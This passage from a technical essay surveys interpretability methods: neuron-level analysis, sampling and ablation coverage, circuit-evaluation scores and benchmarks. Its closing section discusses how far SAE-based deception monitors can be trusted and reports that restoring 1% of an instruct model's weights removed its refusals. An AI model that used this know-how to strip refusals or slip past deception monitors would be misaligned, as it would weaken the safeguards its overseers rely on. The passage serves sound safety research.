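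Goodfire's 2026 essays dispute how common truly polysemantic neurons are. According to Shilov and colleagues' summary of the first, Cammarata proposes that much apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons generalising across related patterns. A neuron that seems to respond to unrelated things may be responding to something they share, much as the Aniston neuron's response to Lisa Kudrow may have reflected the show in which both actresses appeared. In the second essay, *Neurons as an interpretable basis*, Tigges and colleagues report sparse neuron computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and find that short descriptions could predict when neurons would be strongly active.

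This is useful evidence, because a description that predicts a neuron's activity on new text does more than fit examples already seen. But predicting strong activity doesn't show that weak activity is unimportant. The same problem arose with the weak responses of human neurons.

Arora and colleagues take a more practical position. They recommend trying neurons first until researchers know more about a model's true features, and comparing new learned methods with MLP neurons. Neurons require no extra training, and researchers can follow them throughout a model's training without fitting new autoencoders.

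They also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Out of 257 neurons with high attribution scores, they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Scaling a group's activity up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. When they suppressed the Texas group, for example, the model named the capital of another state.

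This shows that some neurons are useful for studying a step of reasoning. It doesn't show that most neurons in a circuit are easy to interpret, because Arora and colleagues chose the 23 neurons based on their descriptions. The labels were also approximate, as one of the two neurons in the Dallas group responded mainly to Houston. Arora and colleagues say that reasonably comprehensive circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

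Part of the disagreement may come from studying different models. Gurnee and colleagues used models with a standard MLP, while Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron's activity is the product of two signals. Arora and colleagues suggest that gating may let a model fit in more features without losing sparsity. They haven't tested this by training otherwise identical models with and without gates.

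The two sides may also be right about different computations. Gurnee and colleagues describe earlier work on toy models in which the most common and important features got their own neurons, while rarer ones shared neurons. Shilov and colleagues similarly speculate that frequent computations with precise answers, such as closing a parenthesis, are worth a small dedicated group of units. But their search finds frequent behaviours more easily, so its results are weak evidence about how the model handles rare ones.

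## How much of a model has to be measured?

Whichever kind of unit researchers choose, they have to decide how many units to test, in what combinations and on how many inputs. They can rarely test everything, and for some questions they don't need to. They can estimate how common a property is in a model of any size by testing a few hundred randomly chosen neurons, but that sample will almost never include every part of a small mechanism.

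### A random tenth of the units

Suppose a mechanism has six units, like the six neurons that help Llama-3.1-8B choose a word after "an", and a study tests a random 10% of the model's units. The chance of missing all six is 0.9^6, or 53%, so the chance of including at least one is 47%. The chance of including all six is 0.1^6, or one in a million. For a 50% chance of including all six, the study would have to test 89% of the units.

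Sampling one of the six neurons for "an" may not be enough to identify it, because ablating any one of them has almost no effect while the other five are working.

If no neuron in a random sample has some property, the sample still limits how common that property can be. If a fraction x of all neurons has the property, the chance that 300 random neurons all lack it is (1 − x)^300, which falls to 5% at x = 1%. The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of the neurons have it. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so about 4,600 could still have the property, far more than the 28 that do most of the addition in layer 18. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of six particular neurons, the researcher would have to test about 180,000.

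This limit assumes that the test always detects the property. If the test detects it only half the time, the limit doubles to about 2%. The sample also has to come from the whole model, because 300 neurons from one layer set no limit for the other layers.

A sample of 300 neurons is enough to measure something common. If 30 of them respond to punctuation, the share in the whole model is probably between 7% and 13%, whether the model has half a million neurons or half a billion. So researchers don't have to measure every component to estimate a proportion or an average. They need much more complete coverage to show that a small mechanism doesn't exist, or that they have found all of its parts.

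### Combinations

Testing every unit separately is often affordable, but the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of units:

| Units to test | GPT-2 small's heads | Geneformer features in one layer | Llama-3.1-8B's MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each one alone | 144 | 4,065 | 458,752 |
| Every pair | 10,296 | 8.3 million | 105 billion |
| Every set of three | 487,344 | 11 billion | 16 quadrillion |
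| Every subset | 2^144 | 2^4,065 | 2^458,752 |

Ablating every MLP neuron in Llama-3.1-8B separately on one prompt would take about 13 hours if each test took a tenth of a second. At that rate, testing every pair would take more than 300 years. Even GPT-2 small, with 144 attention heads, has 2^144 (about 2 × 10^43) subsets of heads, too many to test.

### Every feature in one layer

The Geneformer column comes from Kendiukhov (2026), *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*. Geneformer is a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells, and it treats genes much as a language model treats words. Kendiukhov used a sparse autoencoder with 4,608 features for layer 5, ablated each of the 4,065 that were active often enough, and measured how features in three later layers responded. He counted a response as an edge if it was consistent across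 cells and larger than half a standard deviation.

This produced 1,393,850 edges, which the study describes as a 27-fold increase over earlier work that traced only 30 features. The comparison is not like for like. The earlier total of 52,116 edges comes from Kendiukhov's *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), where it covers 120 features in four layers. For the 30 features in layer 5, that paper gives 41,684 edges. (Its figures for the four layers add up to far more than 52,116, so at least one of these counts must mean something different.)

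The two runs also used different numbers of cells and measured different numbers of later layers:

| | Earlier run, layer 5 | Exhaustive run |
|---|---|---|
| Features traced | 30 | 4,065 |
| Cells per feature | 200 | 20 |
| Later layers measured | 12 | 3 |
| Edges per feature, all measured layers | 1,389 | 343 |
| Edges per feature into layer 6 | 191 | 171 |
| Edges per feature into layer 17 | 62 | 63 |

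The last two rows give the fairest comparison, and their values are close. The 30 features already gave a good estimate of how widely a typical feature's effects spread. The total rose mainly because Kendiukhov traced 135 times as many features. The agreement could be partly luck, since using fewer cells makes each effect size noisier, which can push an edge to either side of the cut-off.

The exhaustive run was much better at finding unusual features. The median feature had 284 edges, but 72 features had more than 1,000 and the largest had 2,138. A random sample of 30 features would have a 42% chance of including at least one of those 72 hubs and less than a 1% chance of including the largest. Kendiukhov suggests that the hubs may be bottlenecks for the model's computation. From the published counts, however, they have only 6–7% of all the edges, about four times their share of the features.

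Kendiukhov also argues that the earlier work was biased because it chose features with clear biological labels, and 8 of the top 20 hubs have no label. But that is 40%, compared with 46% of all the traced features, so hubs lack labels no more often than other features do. Choosing labelled features would have excluded those eight hubs, but it doesn't seem to have distorted the picture of the average feature.

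Tracing this one layer took 17.7 hours on a laptop, or about 16 seconds per feature. At that rate, tracing all pairs of features in the layer would take about four years, and tracing all sets of three would take about 5,600 years.

### Redundant, or both needed?

Kendiukhov could therefore test only a tiny fraction of the combinations, and chose eight sets of three features with related biological labels. For each set, he divided the effect of ablating all three features together by the sum of their separate effects. The ratio averaged 0.59 for sets from the same biological pathway, compared with 0.74 for pairs in the earlier work. He interprets these ratios as evidence that redundancy deepens as more features are removed.

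The ratio is also below 1 when the model needs every feature in the set. For example, the AND gate described earlier has a ratio of 0.5. Units that back each other up, however, have a joint effect greater than the sum of their individual effects.

Suppose ablating each of three features halves whatever activity remains in a later feature. Ablating two then removes 75% of the activity, while their separate effects add up to 100%, so the ratio is 0.75. Ablating all three removes 87.5%, while their separate effects add up to 150%, so the ratio is 0.58. These are almost exactly the ratios in the study, even though no feature in this example is a spare copy of another. The ratios therefore can't rule out that Geneformer works this way, but the match doesn't show that it does, because the study measured effects in standard deviations, not percentages.

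This explanation is plausible because each set had one feature from each of layers 0, 5 and 11, so the earlier features could be feeding the later ones. There may also be a floor effect. The autoencoders allow only 32 features to be active at a time, and once an ablation has silenced a later feature, further ablations can't reduce its activity.

Joint effects exceeded the sum in only 7 of the 5,000 cases, which suggests that these particular features rarely act as backups for one another. Kendiukhov concludes instead that the model has no logical gates that need several features at once. The results are weaker evidence for that, because such gates would produce joint effects below the sum, which he found in 94% of cases.

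### Why random pairs find nothing

Sampling pairs at random reduces the number to test, but it works badly when only a few units interact. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this using a published simulation of how a fly's nervous system produces the rhythm of walking. The simulation has 4,604 neurons. Mahdavi and colleagues always kept the neuron that receives the stimulus and the 144 motor neurons, which left 4,459 that they could remove.

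Earlier researchers had found that three of those 4,459 neurons were enough to keep the rhythm. Mahdavi and colleagues confirmed this in 32 versions of the simulation with different random parameters, and found that removing any one of the three made the reduced circuit fail in every version. Removing both neurons in one pair did no more damage than removing either one, which gave an interaction of −0.89 on a scale where total damage is about 1. Kendiukhov reads the same pattern as redundancy, but this circuit needs both neurons.

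In a test of 24 random pairs from elsewhere in the network, every interaction was exactly zero. The 4,459 neurons form about 9.9 million pairs, only three of which contain two of the important neurons. The chance that 24 random pairs would include one of those three is about 1 in 140,000. A researcher who saw only the random pairs might conclude that the effects of neurons in this network are additive.

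A larger simulation, covering the whole nervous system of a male fly, showed a similar problem. The interactions in 80 random pairs were negligible, but performance still depended greatly on which neurons remained. With only the input and motor neurons, the simulation failed every test. Adding 93 neurons chosen by a search was enough to pass, although the lenient standard allowed the response to lose up to half its quality. Adding 788 random neurons helped less.

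In small artificial systems, 42% of pairs chosen from a pool of likely candidates did extra damage together, compared with 14% of random pairs. But this approach found no such pairs in a system where the interacting neurons sat in separate blocks, because the method didn't account for the blocks.

### Testing many units at once

Finding the necessary units can take far fewer tests than there are units. The researcher first removes a large group of units together. If the behaviour survives, that single test shows the model can do without the whole group. If it fails, the researcher splits the group and tests the parts.

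Mahdavi and colleagues used this method to reduce the walking simulation to three removable neurons in five of seven runs. Those five runs took 66 to 97 tests each, whereas removing every neuron separately would take 4,459. The other two runs got stuck with many unnecessary neurons still in place, and one still had 4,046 neurons. Two of the five successful runs kept a different third neuron, and the resulting circuit failed a stricter test.

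The method is most efficient if every group that fails contains a necessary unit. Backup units break this rule, so the researcher has to check whether removals that were safe separately are also safe together. In small systems with a redundant pair, about 73% of these checks failed, compared with none in systems whose effects were additive.

Similar searches can also work in language models. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with GPT-2 small's design and divided it into 46,080 components. These were its MLP neurons and its attention channels, each of which is one of the 64 numbers that a head outputs. For each prediction, he looked for a small set of components that could produce the same next token when every other component at that position was set to zero. The search usually took a few dozen runs of the model, and the median set had eight components. Eight random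 components did not produce the right token in any of 115 predictions.

These sets are small partly because all components at earlier positions in the text keep working. Between a quarter and a third of each set's members are attention channels, which a search limited to MLP neurons would have missed. A search that uses little compute also finds only one of several possible sets. When Oskin started the search from different components, the two sets had no members in common in a fifth of cases.

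### How many inputs are enough?

Even a test of every unit in a model is a sample if it uses a limited range of inputs. The run that traced every layer-5 feature in Geneformer used only K562 cells, a laboratory line of leukaemia cells. In the earlier study, Kendiukhov used the same autoencoders to compare these cells with healthy immune, kidney and lung cells. Layer-0 features averaged 236 edges into layer 5 on the K562 cells and 75 on the others. He had chosen the features for their labels in K562 cells, which may explain much of the gap.

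Oskin provides a much larger sample of inputs. Over 1.5 million predictions, he recorded which components contributed most directly to the score of the predicted token. The table shows how many of the 46,080 components ever appeared on these lists:

| Components listed for each prediction | Appeared at least once | Appeared at least 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 | 42.6% | 32.1% |
| Top 20 | 64.9% | 54.3% |
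| Enough to supply 90% of the net score (median 53) | 85.9% | 57.2% |

In the last row, about 29% of the components appeared between 1 and 19 times in 1.5 million predictions. Each of these components matters directly for at most about one prediction in 79,000, so a study of 1,000 prompts would have little more than a 1% chance of including a prediction where a particular one matters. If the study found that the component does nothing, the result would reflect the choice of prompts more than the component's role in the model.

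Adding more inputs would not reveal every component that matters, because these lists count only what a component writes directly to the output, and some components act by changing what later ones do. When Oskin looked one step back, at what drives the strongest contributors, about a third of the leading components had never been among the top contributors to a prediction.

### Estimating what remains unseen

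Researchers can estimate how much a sample of inputs has missed without knowing the full list of units. The Good–Turing estimate does this by counting the units that have appeared only once. Ecologists use the same idea to judge how many species a survey has missed.

Suppose that a study finds a circuit for each of 200 random prompts, and that 300 units appear in the circuit for exactly one prompt. If the researchers had left out one prompt at random, they would have missed an average of 300/200 = 1.5 units. The next prompt should therefore add about 1.5 new units:

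expected new units in the next circuit ≈ units found on exactly one prompt / number of prompts

If each circuit has ten units, about 15% of the units in the next circuit will be new. The researchers then know their list is incomplete, even if they have seen the main units many times.

The formula estimates how often unseen units will turn up, but gives little information about how many there are. An expected 1.5 new units per prompt could come from a few dozen fairly common units or from thousands of very rare ones. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao gives a rough minimum for the number of unseen units. If 300 units appear on exactly one prompt and 100 appear on exactly two, at least about 300²/(2 × 100) = 450 more units are unseen.

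To use these formulas, researchers need a separate list of units for each prompt, or at least counts of the units that appeared on exactly one prompt and on exactly two. A single circuit averaged over all the prompts doesn't provide that information, and neither does the finding that Shilov and colleagues' communities covered at least one layer on 10.3% of prompts. The prompts must also be a random sample of the inputs the claim covers. Two hundred sentences from one template would probably produce a low estimate, but it would apply only to further sentences from that template.

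Oskin doesn't report how many components appeared exactly once, but it can't be more than about 13,200, the number that appeared between 1 and 19 times. Dividing that by 1.5 million predictions gives fewer than 0.01 new components per prediction. His sample had therefore found nearly all the components that matter directly for ordinary predictions, even though 14% of the model's components had never appeared. Predictions from the same text aren't independent, so the true figure for a new kind of text could be higher.

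None of this accounts for units that the test can't detect, such as dormant backups, which will be missing from every prompt's list.

### What attribution saves, and what it assumes

Ablating each of Llama-3.1-8B's MLP neurons on 300 prompts would take about 138 million runs of the model. Gradient-based attribution needs only three passes per prompt, or 900 altogether.

The saving depends on the linearity assumption discussed earlier, which fails for units with backups. Adding up the scores also assumes that removing some components doesn't change what the others do. Oskin tested this second assumption with scores for what each component writes directly to the output, which need no gradients. When he removed the 4, 16 or 64 highest-scoring components, the right token's score fell by only 42–50% of the predicted amount, because the remaining components changed their output.

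Attribution also doesn't determine how many units to keep, and the usual rules can give very different answers. Suppose that two units each add 5 to a token's score, 100 units each add 1 and another 100 each subtract 1. The net score is 10, and the two strongest units are enough to supply 90% of it. But the absolute values of the contributions sum to 210, and reaching 90% of that takes 181 units. In Oskin's model, the choice between these two rules changed the median count from 53 components to 23,971.

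He argues for the smaller count because most of the opposing contributions cancel and don't favour any particular token. That is reasonable if the other components keep working and cancelling. But removing half of them might not be safe, since the remaining contributions might no longer cancel.

### Sampling Shapley values

Shapley values, which come from game theory, account for combinations of units that single ablations miss. A unit's Shapley value is the extra damage done by removing it, averaged over every order in which all the units could be removed one at a time. The values add up to the damage from removing every unit.

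In the OR gate described earlier, removing one head does no damage, and then removing the other does damage of 1. Each head is removed second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. Single ablations would give both heads a score of zero. But the heads in the AND gate also have Shapley values of 0.5, because there the first removal does all the damage. Shapley values can therefore show that both heads matter without showing whether the model needs both of them or only one.

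Calculating the values exactly would mean testing every subset, so researchers average over a random sample of orders. For GPT-2 small's 144 heads, 1,000 orders take 144,000 tests per prompt. If the damage measured for a head is 0 in half the orders and 1 in the other half, the typical error in its estimated value is only about 0.016. For Llama-3.1-8B's MLP neurons, a single order would take 458,752 tests, so researchers would first have to group the neurons or choose a shortlist.

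The method assumes that it makes sense to average over models with very different amounts of damage. In a random order, half the units are removed after the other half have already gone, when the behaviour may have disappeared. Including these removals in the average can hide the interactions the researchers wanted to find.

Suppose an answer depends on 20 units and on at least one of two others, A and B. Removing B does damage only if A is already gone and the other 20 are all still there. That happens in 1 of every 462 removal orders, or about twice in a sample of 1,000. A and B would each get about 0.2% of the credit, while each of the 20 would get about 5%. Researchers could avoid this by sampling only small removals, which keep the model close to normal, but they would again have to find the few pairs that matter among all possible pairs.

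## How can an evaluation check that nothing important was left out?

Because researchers can't test every combination of units, they check a proposed circuit with a few summary scores. Two toy models show that each score can reveal some omissions and miss others.

In the first model, the margin is 4 if unit A or unit B is working and 0 otherwise. The second model also needs unit C, so its margin is 4 only if C is working along with A or B. The last column of the table shows the result of removing the circuit and searching for another one in what remains.

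| The model needs | Proposed circuit | Faithfulness (best is 1) | Completeness score (best is 0) | Largest incompleteness (best is 0) | Second circuit after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | 1 | 1 | 4 | B |
| A or B | A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |
| C, and A or B | A, C | 1 | 0 | 4 | None |
| C, and A or B | A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |

In the first model, the circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful, but its completeness score exposes the missing parallel route through B.

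In the second model, even the completeness score doesn't show that B was left out. Removing A and C destroys the answer, but only because C is gone. Only the incompleteness test reveals the omission, because removing A alone breaks the isolated circuit but doesn't harm the full model. The researcher has to try that particular subset, which is easy with two units but hard with 26 heads.

None of these scores penalises a circuit for being too large. The whole model would pass every test in the table, so a good score means little unless the circuit's size is also reported.

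### Searching again after removing the circuit

In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) ran the search in the last column on four language models to study how models choose between living and non-living nouns. For example, "The bridge was inspected by the" should be followed by a word like "engineer", and "The bridge was flooded by the" by one like "storm". They ranked the connections between components with EAP-IG, an attribution method based on integrated gradients. Of the sets of top-ranked connections they tested, they kept the smallest that reached 85% faithfulness. It contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7–13% in the other models.

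Punzo and colleagues removed this circuit, reran the attribution on the rest of the model and tested new circuits of many sizes. They also repeated the search after removing only the 20 highest-ranked connections.

| Faithfulness | GPT-2 Small | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best new circuit after removing the whole circuit | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.00007 | 0.00003 |
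| Best new circuit after removing the top 20 | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.016 |
| Everything that remains after removing the top 20 | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.056 | 0.015 |

No second circuit appeared in any of the models. Punzo and colleagues take this as evidence that the connections they found are necessary, but they warn that the test can't rule out every kind of backup. A backup might appear only with a different objective or different data, or it might be spread over many more connections.

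The last row of the table suggests another limit. Removing 20 connections had already left the models almost unable to do the task, so there was very little left for the new search to find. Some of those connections may be bottlenecks, like unit C. One of the highest-scoring runs from the input to the first MLP, and if later components depend on it, removing it would also disable any backups among them. The result is good evidence against a separate second route through the model, but weak evidence against backups along the main route. Finding those backups requires removing A while leaving C in place, which is what conditional co-ablation is meant to do.

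### What random controls rule out

Researchers often compare a circuit with random sets of the same number of units. The comparison is fairer when these sets come from the same layers as the circuit, because units in some layers affect far more of the later computation than units in others. If the circuit does better than the random sets, its units matter more than typical units in those layers.

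Comparing a circuit with random sets of the same size can't detect missing units. Suppose 200 of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 MLP neurons matter for a task and a researcher has found only 100 of them. A random set of 100 neurons would contain an average of 0.04 important ones, so the incomplete circuit would easily outperform nearly every random set.

As a more demanding control, Punzo and colleagues compared their top 20 connections with other sets of 20 from ranks 21 to 200, including 100 random sets. Removing the top 20 brought faithfulness below 0.06 in every model, while removing the most damaging alternative set left it at 0.58 or higher. The top 20 therefore matter more than other highly ranked connections, at least while the rest of the model is intact.

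A circuit can also pass because its units are important for everything the model does. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) test for this in *Slaying the Hydra* by removing a task's circuit and measuring the damage to other tasks. Their "kill" score is 1 minus the completeness score, so higher is better. Their "net" score is kill minus the average damage to the other tasks. If removing a circuit eliminates 90% of the margin on its own task and an average of 95% on the others, kill is 0.9 but net is −0.05.

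This changed the assessment of some methods. In Qwen3-1.7B, a version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill in four of five tasks, but its net score was negative in three of the five. A circuit can therefore score well on completeness because removing it takes out general-purpose units, even if it leaves out units specific to the task.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tried to find better circuits by removing sets of attention heads together, starting with large sets and gradually shrinking them. In some runs, they held later heads at their normal values so that these couldn't compensate. For the sentences about Mary and John, holding the later heads fixed corrected the ranking of the main heads in GPT-2 small. The effect of the name movers rose from 0.14 to 1.16, while that of their backups fell from 0.74 to 0.60.

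But the practical gain was small. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the method's kill score averaged 0.65 with one fixed configuration per model, compared with 0.64 for a ranking based on exact single-head effects. Holding all eligible later heads at their normal values made the final circuits worse in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B.

### Replacement values from other inputs

The score also depends on what replaces the missing units' activity. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested the same 26-head circuit from GPT-2 small with three kinds of replacement. Its faithfulness was 0.956 with average values, 0.906 with optimal constants and 0.644 with values from another sentence.

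*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses values from a matched input. One argument for this choice is that every unit then takes a value it would have on some input, which zeros and averages don't guarantee. Such values are also less likely to leak information about the original prompt, which the averages did in Dhawan's fly circuits.

But this kind of replacement reveals only units whose activity differs between the two inputs. It would miss a unit that signals only that the next word should be a name, even if the model couldn't answer without it. Zeroing the unit would reveal that dependence, but it could also make a constant signal look like part of the mechanism for choosing the answer, as with Yavuz's questions about capitals. Reporting both results lets a reader distinguish a unit the model needs from one that carries the information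 in question.

Mueller and colleagues point out that the choice of second input partly defines the task. If that input has a random name in place of the original one, the circuit only has to make the right name more likely than a random name.

### Inputs that the search never saw

Testing a circuit on new prompts shows whether it depends on particular examples. Punzo and colleagues chose each circuit using 500 pairs of prompts and tested it on about 4,000 others, where it reached the required faithfulness. But all of these pairs followed the same template, so they could not have revealed the failure that appeared when the researchers took sentences from another dataset and replaced the common nouns with the names of people and things. On these sentences, the full models chose the right kind of name 84–94% of the time, while the circuits did so only 5–52% of the time.

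Researchers also commonly discard prompts that the model gets wrong. Punzo and colleagues kept only the pairs on which the model behaved as intended, roughly half of the total, so their circuits describe its successes. Zhang and colleagues tested whether circuits also reproduce a model's mistakes.

On sentences like the one about Mary and John, using average replacement values, four circuits agreed with GPT-2 small on 97.3–99.5% of the prompts it answered correctly, but on only 11.4–41.7% of those it got wrong. Errors are so rare that an overall score would hide this low agreement. In one test set, the model made 225 errors on 26,000 prompts, so a circuit that reproduced none of them could still agree with the model 99.1% of the time.

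Part of the gap in agreement between correct answers and errors may arise because models often make errors when two answers have similar scores, and a small disturbance can then change the choice. On difficult science questions, one circuit for Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the model on 80.0% of its correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. Agreement fell to 46.7% for correct answers with score margins similar to those of the errors. In GPT-2 small, however, the gap remained for every circuit after Zhang and colleagues matched the margins.

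They then looked for the parts missing from the 26-head circuit and restored 63 combinations of an attention head and a position in the sentence. This raised the share of errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points.

Because there are only two candidate names, every error is a choice of the repeated one. Anything that favours that name will therefore reproduce some errors, whether or not it plays this role in the model. But the 63 additions did better than both a simple bias towards the repeated name and random additions of matching size. This is good evidence that a highly faithful circuit had left out components that affect the model's choices.

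### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark measures

MIB, a benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, compares methods for finding circuits. It covers four language models and tasks that include arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and the sentences about Mary and John. Each method ranks a model's components or connections, and the benchmark measures the faithfulness of circuits ranging in size from 0.1% of the model to all of it. Final scores come from a private test set.

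MIB summarises the results with two scores. CPR (the integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. CMD (the integrated circuit–model distance) is the area between that curve and the line at 1, so 0 is best. A method whose circuits matched the model at every size would get that score and a CPR of 1.

Neither score involves removing the circuit from the model, so MIB doesn't test completeness. A circuit that kept A and left out B would get the full score for that part of the mechanism. Small circuits also have little effect on the scores, because the area is measured on a linear scale. Circuits with 50–100% of the model determine half of each score, and those with less than 1% determine under a hundredth of it.

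MIB tests for omissions directly in one model, which Mueller and colleagues trained to use a known circuit. They measured the probability that a method ranks a connection from the true circuit above one from outside it. The best method scored 0.81 and a random ranking scored 0.44. Ablating each connection separately scored only 0.28, although it measures each connection's effect exactly. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for this slow method, which may explain some of the failure, but they also note that the effects of ablating connections separately may not predict the effect of ablating them together.

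In the original results, a version of EAP-IG performed best on average. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which new entries improved on it. By then, the best CMD scores were between 0.01 and 0.03 for the sentences about Mary and John, depending on the model, but still 0.18 for the hardest science questions. RelP, the method that Arora and colleagues used to find neuron circuits, later had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second-best on the other two.

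The method MAttr then took first place on the public leaderboard. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. MAttr learns a ranking by training on circuits of randomly chosen sizes, with the aim of preserving the right answer at each size.

A CPR of 5.6 means the circuits favoured the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. This can happen when a circuit leaves out components that work against the answer. Such a circuit is useful for finding what supports a behaviour, but it doesn't closely reproduce the model. The MAttr paper itself warns that CPR has no upper limit and that large circuits dominate it.

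Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr's released circuits with their own on 12 combinations of model and task. They summed 1 − CMD across the combinations, so the best possible total was 12. Their circuits scored 9.1 and MAttr's scored 1.0, mostly because CMD penalises overshooting. MAttr still did better at finding small faithful circuits, so its low total doesn't make it worse for every purpose.

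### Does the circuit change with the sample of prompts?

A circuit may also depend on which prompts the researcher sampled. To check this, researchers repeat the search with new samples and divide the number of connections that two circuits share by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 80, they have 120 distinct connections in total, so their overlap is 80/120, or 0.67.

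*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample and finds that a connection's importance varies between prompts, even when measured by real interventions. Averaging over a limited sample and then applying a cut-off can turn small differences in these scores into different circuits. The intervention measurements cover only two tasks in GPT-2 small. The measure of overlap between circuits also counts every connection equally, so the most important connections could stay the same while the others change.

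Later results are mixed. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that a method called CEAP finds circuits at least as stable as EAP-IG's, and that different sentence templates activate different circuits. Punzo and colleagues used EAP-IG and found that circuits from three samples overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0. When they kept the sentence pairs but asked for names instead of common nouns, the overlap between the old and new circuits was only about 0.4 to 0.7. A circuit can be stable across samples of one version of a task and still change considerably when the version changes.

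Some methods select stable components. One entry in the 2025 competition resampled the prompts and discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign. *Certified Circuits* (2026) keeps a component of an image classifier only if it appears in a large enough share of circuits found from altered datasets. The circuits it found for 100 image classes were highly stable across 40 repetitions.

A circuit can be stable across samples and still be incomplete. If units A and B can replace each other, a search that always selects A will never find B, however often researchers repeat it. If the search selects A in half the samples and B in the other half, a rule that keeps only units found in at least 60% of samples would discard both. Before filtering out unstable units, researchers should check whether those units replace one another from sample to sample.

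### Does activating more neurons test more of the model?

Software engineers measure how much of a program's code their tests run. Neuron coverage applies this idea to neural networks. In its simplest form, it is the fraction of neurons whose activity exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. More complex versions are based on combinations of neurons.

The meaning of a coverage percentage depends on the code. In the toy codes from the beginning, testing items A and C activates all four units of the distributed code, so coverage reaches 100% with half the items untested. The local code reaches 100% only after all four items are tested. Full coverage also doesn't show that the model used each active neuron or that the tests included the combinations that cause errors.

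*Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures on five transformer language models. The measures detected variety fairly well, rising as expected with the diversity of the inputs in 26 of 33 configurations and with the number of categories in 30.

The coverage measures were much worse at detecting errors. Inputs that produced wrong outputs added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with harmless noise, which suggests that most of the increase came from novelty. Using coverage to guide the creation of new tests produced slightly more inputs that caused errors (an increase of 4.56% according to the paper's abstract, but 3.35% according to its introduction). High coverage is therefore poor evidence that a test set has exercised the behaviours that matter, though low coverage can show that the set is too narrow.

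### When a safety test finds no warning sign

Safety researchers can use internal measurements to look for problems that don't show up in a model's answers. For example, they might monitor a set of SAE features associated with deception while the model completes some tasks. If none of the features activates, the researchers can directly conclude only that those features were inactive on those tasks, at the layers and positions measured.

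To conclude that the model wasn't deceptive, researchers need evidence that the features would have responded if it had been. They can get some by running the same monitor on cases where they know the model is deceiving someone. These cases need to resemble the deception the test is meant to find, because features that respond when a model follows an instruction to lie may not respond when it misleads someone for another reason. The monitor would also miss anything the autoencoder leaves in its error term.

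Zhang and colleagues found that components that reproduced nearly all of GPT-2 small's ordinary answers failed to reproduce most of its mistakes. Dangerous behaviour may likewise involve components that ordinary prompts don't reveal. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

Changing a behaviour requires much less complete knowledge. The MAttr paper reports that restoring 1% of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's weights to their values before fine-tuning was enough to remove its refusals. This was possible without finding every weight that contributes to refusal. To show that a model could no longer refuse, a developer would also have to look for other prompts, or further training, that bring the refusals back.
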